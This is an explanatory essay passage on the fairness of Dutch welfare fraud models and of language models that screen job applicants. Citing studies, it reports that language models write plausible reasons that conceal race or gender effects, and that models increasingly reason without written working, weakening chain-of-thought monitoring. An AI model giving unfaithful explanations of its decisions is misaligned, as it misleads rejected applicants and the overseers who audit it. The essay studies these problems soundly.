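| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

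The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city decided to equalise the second, because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. It rejected the fourth as too concerned with the model's efficiency.

The second measure can hide an inequality. The published rates imply that, according to the labels, 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation. Suppose the city had reduced wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants to 13.7% of the group, the same as for Dutch applicants. Out of every 1,000 applicants in each group, 137 would then face a needless investigation. But only about 400 of the non-Dutch applicants would have nothing to investigate, compared with about 530 of the Dutch ones. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would therefore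 still have a 34% chance of being investigated, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

### Changing the weights

To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. An invented example shows the usual arithmetic. Suppose there are 100 past cases of people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled as deserving investigation, and 100 of people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them with that label. If nationality and label were unrelated, each group would have 50. The developer therefore multiplies each case by the expected number divided by the actual one:

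| | Deserved investigation | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Western nationality | 50/40 = 1.25 | 50/60 = 0.83 |
| Non-Western nationality | 50/60 = 0.83 | 50/40 = 1.25 |

After retraining, features that stand in for nationality are less useful for the model's predictions. In Amsterdam, retraining almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure. The model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

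As a side effect of the correction, the share of flagged people who had been wrongly flagged differed even more between groups. The original model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened that gap. The journalists found this; the city said that it had not checked whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

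Nobody could have found these gaps by reading the curves alone, because a curve only shows how many points a factor such as a person's addresses adds to the score. Checking whom the model wrongly flags requires data on the applicants' nationality, sex and family situation, and on what investigators found, and the same check works on an opaque model.

### The pilot

The city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023, though accounts differ on the exact months. Pulitzer Center reports that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved flagging. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

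openresearch.amsterdam gives a kinder account, in which the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could compare it only with earlier results.

The threshold, which would have been easy to raise, probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose 7% is the right share and the model's scores were accurate for data split evenly between the two labels. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying those odds by 7/93 to adjust for the real population gives 0.096, a chance of about 9%. An applicant would need a score of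 about 0.93 before an investigation had an even chance of being justified.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, it wrongly flagged about 98 women. The standard error of that 18-person difference is about 13, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. If the model made more wrong flags than this, the same 22% gap would be stronger evidence of bias. The city had promised to show that the model did not discriminate, and 1,600 applications were too few to show that.

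De Koning's team wanted perhaps another year to test and refine the model. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Rotterdam's 500 trees

Rotterdam had taken the opposite approach. From 2017 to 2021 it used a boosted ensemble of decision trees to rank about 30,000 people already on welfare, and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes a model with 500 trees, each up to nine questions deep, and 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

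The city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better than picking people at random. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken some rule, knowingly or not. If the improvement refers to the share of correct picks, about 68 of every 100 people the model selected had broken no rule.

An ensemble of this kind is too complicated to read, but the journalists obtained the model file and, by accident, the training data. They made two copies of the data that differed only in one fact about each person, and compared the scores. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be placed in the high-risk group as people with good Dutch. Some altered records may describe people who could not exist, as with the shuffling methods for feature importance, but the journalists got mostly similar results from a synthetic dataset.

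Age affected the model's scores most, and younger people scored higher. Yet only 52 people in the training data were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have had about 880. The city's public description, Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, says that the algorithm did not process age. The journalists could contradict this because they had the model.

Rotterdam's model was much harder to question for the people it selected. According to Rainforest Journalism Fund, auditors found in 2021 that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) sets out the advice of a committee of academics, ombudsmen and a local politician that later considered what the city could have told them. An honest letter would have had to say how many of the model's decision trees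 selected the recipient for her age and how many for her living arrangements. The committee thought this made it practically impossible to object. It wanted cities to use simpler methods, such as logistic regression, so that a letter could say "your age is between A and B and you live in arrangement C". It also recommended continuing random checks, which would show whether a model had begun to concentrate on one group.

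Rotterdam paused its opaque model in 2021, after years of use, and later gave up on a replacement because the city could not rule out bias. Amsterdam abandoned its readable model for much the same reason, but after only one pilot. Amsterdam probably stopped sooner more because it tested early than because its model was readable. Rotterdam had written code to check for unequal treatment but never used it.

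### SyRI and the duty to be verifiable

The Dutch state disclosed less about its System Risk Indication (SyRI) than either city did about its model. SyRI combined records from different public bodies to flag people for possible welfare, tax or labour fraud. According to AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens*, the ministry said it kept the indicators secret because lawbreakers would otherwise know which stored data to concentrate on. The ministry could give results for only one project, which had produced 113 risk reports.

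In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people SyRI flagged could check how it worked or whether it discriminated. The state bore the consequences of this secrecy, whereas in Wisconsin Eric Loomis bore the consequences of a secret formula that the court could not examine.

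Smart Check would have met this objection far better, because the city published the kinds of data the model used and let outsiders run it. Some of the features, such as previous benefits and registered addresses, came from official records that applicants cannot easily change, which weakens the ministry's argument for secrecy. But a court that can examine a system may still find it disproportionate.

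### Labels and legal justification

The curves in Smart Check show which past applications city employees labelled as worth investigating. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. If employees had been more suspicious of one group, or had treated honest mistakes as signs of fraud, the curves would accurately reproduce that. Weerts gives the example of people who make more mistakes on forms because Dutch is not their first language. A model trained on a loose definition of fraud will tend to select them, and may find more errors without finding more fraud.

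A higher rate of "fraud" in one group could come from bad labels or from a real difference, and it takes knowledge from outside the dataset to tell which. Reweighting changes how much each group's cases count, but it does not solve the problem because nobody knows which individual labels are wrong.

Readable features do help with the legal question. Under Dutch equal treatment law, a neutral-looking practice that particularly disadvantages a protected group needs an objective justification, meaning it must be a suitable and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The organisation must in principle defend each criterion. Weerts thinks this is difficult, if not impossible, with a complex model, because nobody can explain why the part that disadvantages the group is relevant and indispensable. Amsterdam could at least have argued for each of its 15 features.

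Amsterdam would still have needed to show that the model worked. A practice that disadvantages a protected group without being effective is discrimination, however clearly the organisation can explain it. If the journalists' account of the pilot is right, Smart Check would have failed this test.

### Whether staff use a readable model well

The city also relied on an employee to catch the model's mistakes. The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that showing the employee the model's curves may not help. People who saw a model's workings corrected fewer of its large errors and were no better at following it when they should have. Smart Check had nearly twice as many features as the larger model in those experiments.

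A welfare investigator knows her subject better than those participants did, and can ask the applicant for more documents. But a list of reasons could still steer her. If she learns that several old addresses raised the score, she may look for problems with the addresses and overlook an ordinary explanation, such as a divorce. If she then agrees that the case deserves investigation, the city counts a wrong flag as correct, which makes the model appear more accurate than it is.

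Drawing attention to unusual cases helped in the experiments, so Amsterdam could have asked employees to note anything unusual in a file before they saw the score.

### Back to the caseworkers

When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, it returned to caseworkers whose decisions its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told the journalists that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Selection by people can be far more unequal than anything found in the pilot. Weerts cites an audit of checks on Dutch student grants, which found that staff picked students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin.

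Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated, and added that her council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and its own distrust of claimants. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Someone flagged by mistake would then get an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

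The Rotterdam committee also thought a model's purpose should decide which features are acceptable. It opposed using low literacy to select people for strict checks, since literacy is closely related to origin and people who struggle with forms make more innocent mistakes. But it saw good reason to use low literacy to find people who needed help with their applications.

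## Language models that screen job applicants and state their own reasons

Amsterdam's welfare model could use only the 15 facts its developers had picked. A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can read a whole job application, recommend an interview or a rejection, and write a paragraph of reasons. An applicant may find that paragraph easier to follow than a points table, but it is a less reliable explanation of why she was rejected.

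Suppose a hospital has 800 applicants for a job in its payroll office. It could give each application and the job advert to a language model, or it could publish a list of criteria, award points for each and interview everyone who reaches a threshold. A rejected applicant could check the points herself, but any reasons the language model gave would be more output from the same opaque model.

### Why a written reason can be wrong

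A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, basing each on all the text before it. If it writes the decision "reject" first, it then generates reasons that plausibly follow a rejection. This procedure does not compare those reasons with the calculation that led to the decision.

Developers can instead have the model write its reasoning first, a method called chain of thought. The decision then depends partly on the reasoning. If x is the application, r the reasoning and d the decision, then

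P(d | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(d | r, x)

The sum covers every reasoning text the model might write. The applicant's name is part of x, so it can change which reasoning the model writes, for example whether 20 years in the army count as experience or as a poor fit. It can also change which decision follows from the same reasoning. The text doesn't have to mention the name in either case.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes a language model's incomplete explanations, which leave out something that influenced its answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not.

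### Changing one detail

Researchers look for incomplete explanations much as journalists tested Rotterdam's welfare model, by running the same application twice with one detail changed. Suppose they give a model 1,000 applications, first under a woman's name and then under a man's, and the decision changes for 100 of them. Of these, 70 get an interview only under the woman's name and 30 only under the man's, so the interview rate is 4 percentage points higher under the woman's name. If the name made no difference, about 50 of the 100 changed decisions would favor the woman's name, with a standard deviation of 5. A count of 70 is four standard deviations above that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The researchers then check whether any of the reasons given in those 100 cases cite the applicant's sex.

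Changing the name changed the decision for 100 people, so the decisions are less stable than the four-point gap suggests. Some of those decisions might have changed even with the same name, because many models generate text partly at random. A careful tester would therefore also rerun unchanged applications.

The employer can run this test, though a rejected applicant cannot. It is easier to run on a language model than on a human recruiter, who would remember the first copy of the application.

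### The hiring experiments of Karvonen and Marks

Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind on hiring, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave real résumés from information technology workers to eight models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, one of which also told the model not to favour historically disadvantaged groups.

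In a simple set-up like those of earlier studies, the warnings nearly eliminated the gaps. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small, an open model, had a gap between Black and white candidates of 11 percentage points, up from 2. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Across all the experiments, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

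Asking GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap in their decisions, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer that tested its system and later made the instructions stricter could therefore reintroduce a bias it believed it had removed.

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They then examined the reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet, which had extra training in reasoning, on 63 résumés for which its decision changed with the candidate's identity. Again, they found no acknowledgment that race or gender was a factor.

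In one example, a model received the same résumé under two names, Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both responses mentioned about 20 years of experience, a military background and a format that "could be more polished". The model recommended interviewing Williams because her skills were transferable, "despite some format issues". It rejected Baker, and the stated reasons were the format, the military background and a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Each explanation is reasonable on its own, so a reader would need both to see the inconsistency. If Baker reformatted his résumé, he would be fixing something that had not stopped the model from recommending Williams.

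The experiments did not include detailed job descriptions, which real employers normally supply, and they covered only two racial groups. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may have different gaps.

### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Since the warnings were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the model's internal calculations. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, v. They ran the models on invented scenarios that mentioned people of different races and sexes, and averaged the lists for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after scaling, gives a direction u that tracks race or gender. They then replaced each list with

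v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v points along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 4 along this direction and the other averages 2, b is 3, and the edit sets every applicant's value to 3. The rest of the list stays the same.

Editing the four open models this way reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. It also worked when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership of a college's alumni network. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

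The edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate in a realistic set-up from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that can hardly explain all of this 13.5-point rise. Closing a 12-point racial gap entirely by accepting more white candidates would raise the average by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap the same way would add another 6. That makes 12 points in total, so the edit probably affected something else too. Employers that rent a closed model can't use the edit, because it requires access to the model's internals. Even where the edit makes a decision less biased, the model can still give a false reason for it.

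### Biases that nobody thought to test

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to vary race and gender. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose which details to vary. They used the same collection of résumés and seven models. They flagged a detail if changing it significantly shifted decisions and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

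Five of the seven models favoured women but usually did not cite gender, and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names. The shifts were mostly 3 to 5 points. One model, QwQ-32B, also preferred candidates who knew Spanish, although the job description did not ask for any language. On loan applications, three models favoured people with better English and two favoured a formal tone, which a bank would probably not have thought to test for.

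In a test, the method found 85% of the secret biases that researchers had planted in a model. But about a third of the biases it reported in the main experiments had confidence intervals that included zero, so the individual figures are rough. Some of the details it flagged may also be legitimate reasons that the model didn't mention.

A model can mention race or gender more often without being more honest about using them. Grok 4.1 Fast commented on applicants' demographics far more than the other models did. In loan decisions, it sometimes called these details irrelevant, yet its approval rate was still 2.1 percentage points higher for women.

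Studies differ on the direction of bias. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on résumés from Singapore with the names removed. The models could infer ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies and activities, and they favoured details associated with Chinese and white men. Asking for explanations sometimes increased the bias, but it removed the gap in one of Karvonen and Marks's set-ups. An employer therefore has to test its own model with its own prompt and applicants.

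A test for bias can itself make a model look biased. Some researchers make the model choose between two résumés. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that across 41,717 such comparisons, one group won about 39 times for every 100 wins by the other (a selection-rate ratio of 0.39). The format and order of the résumés caused this gap, not the candidates' identity. Karvonen and Marks avoided this problem because their models judged each résumé separately.

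Language models that must choose between candidates can also give unsound reasons. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), some models described two candidates as equally qualified, then picked one for "better formatting" although the formatting was similar.

### Evidence that stated reasons help

An explanation can leave something out and still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps someone predict its next. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked, for instance, whether an employee would soon leave a company. Five other models then predicted the answer for a similar person who differed in at most two facts, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removed:

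gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks.

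These results are compatible with the hiring experiments. If a name changes four decisions in 100, an explanation that omits it can still describe most of what matters and improve predictions, and the omission is serious only for those four decisions. Mayne and colleagues also found that about 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. For example, GPT-5.2 cited the principle of not intervening when it let a car hit four men instead of four women, but it intervened when the researchers swapped the sexes.

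*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that prompting can make a model's explanations more convincing without making them more faithful. A hospital that kept adjusting its prompt until its rejection letters to job applicants read well could end up with letters that are harder to doubt but no more accurate about why the model rejected someone.

### Supplying what was missing

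Rejected applicants are often told that they lacked something, and they would like to know whether getting it would help. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested whether supplying what was missing helped, using six small open models. The "candidates" were possible answers to quiz questions, each with a short profile. When a model's stated reason for rejecting one was a missing fact, such as a date of death, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and asked again. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

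In one of three set-ups, adding the missing fact changed the choice significantly more often than adding the irrelevant sentence did. In the other two, the difference could have been due to chance. In an earlier pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

Job applications are longer than these profiles, and larger models would probably make fewer such mistakes. But an applicant could easily contest the false complaints. If a letter says she listed no qualification, she can point to the line where she did, whereas she has nothing definite to correct if it calls her experience "less relevant".

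### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A model's written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model cannot reach the answer without it. Karvonen and Marks suggest that this may be true of hard problems, but a model can screen a résumé without writing out its reasoning, and can then write almost any justification for its decision.

Hard problems may not make models write out their reasoning as reliably as they used to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor advanced models are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, the institute found that models can now solve harder mathematics problems without writing out their working. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*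 (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. None of this work is about hiring, but it gives employers little reason to expect that newer models will have to write out more of their reasoning.

### What a fixed form leaves out

The argument for language models is that they can recognise relevant facts in an application that a form doesn't ask for. One applicant to the hospital writes, "For four years I made sure that all 40 people at my uncle's bakery got paid on time." She has done payroll work, but a search for the word "payroll" would miss it. Another explains that he spent two years caring for his father, which a form might record only as a gap in employment.

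Human recruiters can too, but they may not read 800 applications carefully. Even a fully transparent points score would reject the bakery applicant every time if its criteria were badly chosen. But the hospital, like a lender, doesn't know how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so it cannot easily tell which method picks better staff.

A lender could use an opaque model only to approve people its points score would reject. The hospital could similarly use a language model only to find applicants to reconsider among those its score would reject. The model would quote the passage the score didn't account for, and a recruiter would check it and decide. The model might still find more such passages in one group's applications than in another's.

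### Extracting facts and scoring them

A hospital could also combine the two methods from the start. The language model would look for a few stated facts and copy the sentence that supports each one, and a published points table would make the decision. The bakery applicant's record might look like this, with 5 points needed for an interview:

| Criterion | Points available | Evidence extracted | Points given |
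|---|---|---|---|
| At least three years of payroll work | 3 | None found | 0 |
| Payroll qualification | 2 | "Certificate in payroll, 2021" | 2 |
| Experience with the hospital's software | 2 | "I use it every day in my current job" | 2 |
| Has supervised staff | 1 | None found | 0 |

The applicant has 4 points and gets no interview. But she can see that the model missed the sentence about the bakery and that counting it would give her 7, so she can complain without relying on anyone's account of how the model works.

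Extraction remains the weak point. If the model gets each line right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, about 92 of the 800 applicants would have at least one error in their four lines, though many errors would not change the result. The supporting quotations make invented facts easy to spot, but only the applicant is likely to notice an omitted fact, so she needs to see the record before the hospital decides.

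The model could also extract facts more reliably for some groups than for others. Suppose it recognises supervision in 95% of men's applications that mention it and 91% of women's. If one in five of these applicants needs that point to reach the threshold, the gap of four percentage points in extraction becomes a 0.8-point gap in interviews. Removing names would help only partly, given what Tan and colleagues' models inferred from languages and hobbies. But the hospital can test each line by changing the name and checking whether the extracted fact changes. It can also check the fact against the application, which it cannot do with an overall judgement such as "strong candidate".

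This works only if the criteria are factual. If one line awarded 3 points for "leadership potential", the score would be readable but would again depend on the model's opinion, much as the FICO table depended on the credit bureau's own score.

### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are still deciding who is responsible when screening software discriminates. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court held that Workday was not an employment agency but could plausibly count as an agent of the employers that used its tools. In May 2025 the court provisionally let people aged 40 or over join a collective claim, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim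 Class Action* (2025) reports. In June 2026 the court allowed claims under California law to continue. It has not yet ruled on whether the tools discriminated.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action that could cover millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027. Workday argues that employers made the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features didn't make rejection or silence more likely, because people who sue over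 rejections have mostly been turned down or ignored.

The Workday case is about tools that match applications to jobs and find past applicants, not about written reasons, but it shows how little applicants may know about their own rejections. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. That helps applicants who can already show discrimination. European courts require an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so an employer there would take a risk by relying on a model's own explanation. To join the age claim against Workday, applicants must show that its AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, which a stored record like the bakery applicant's would immediately establish.
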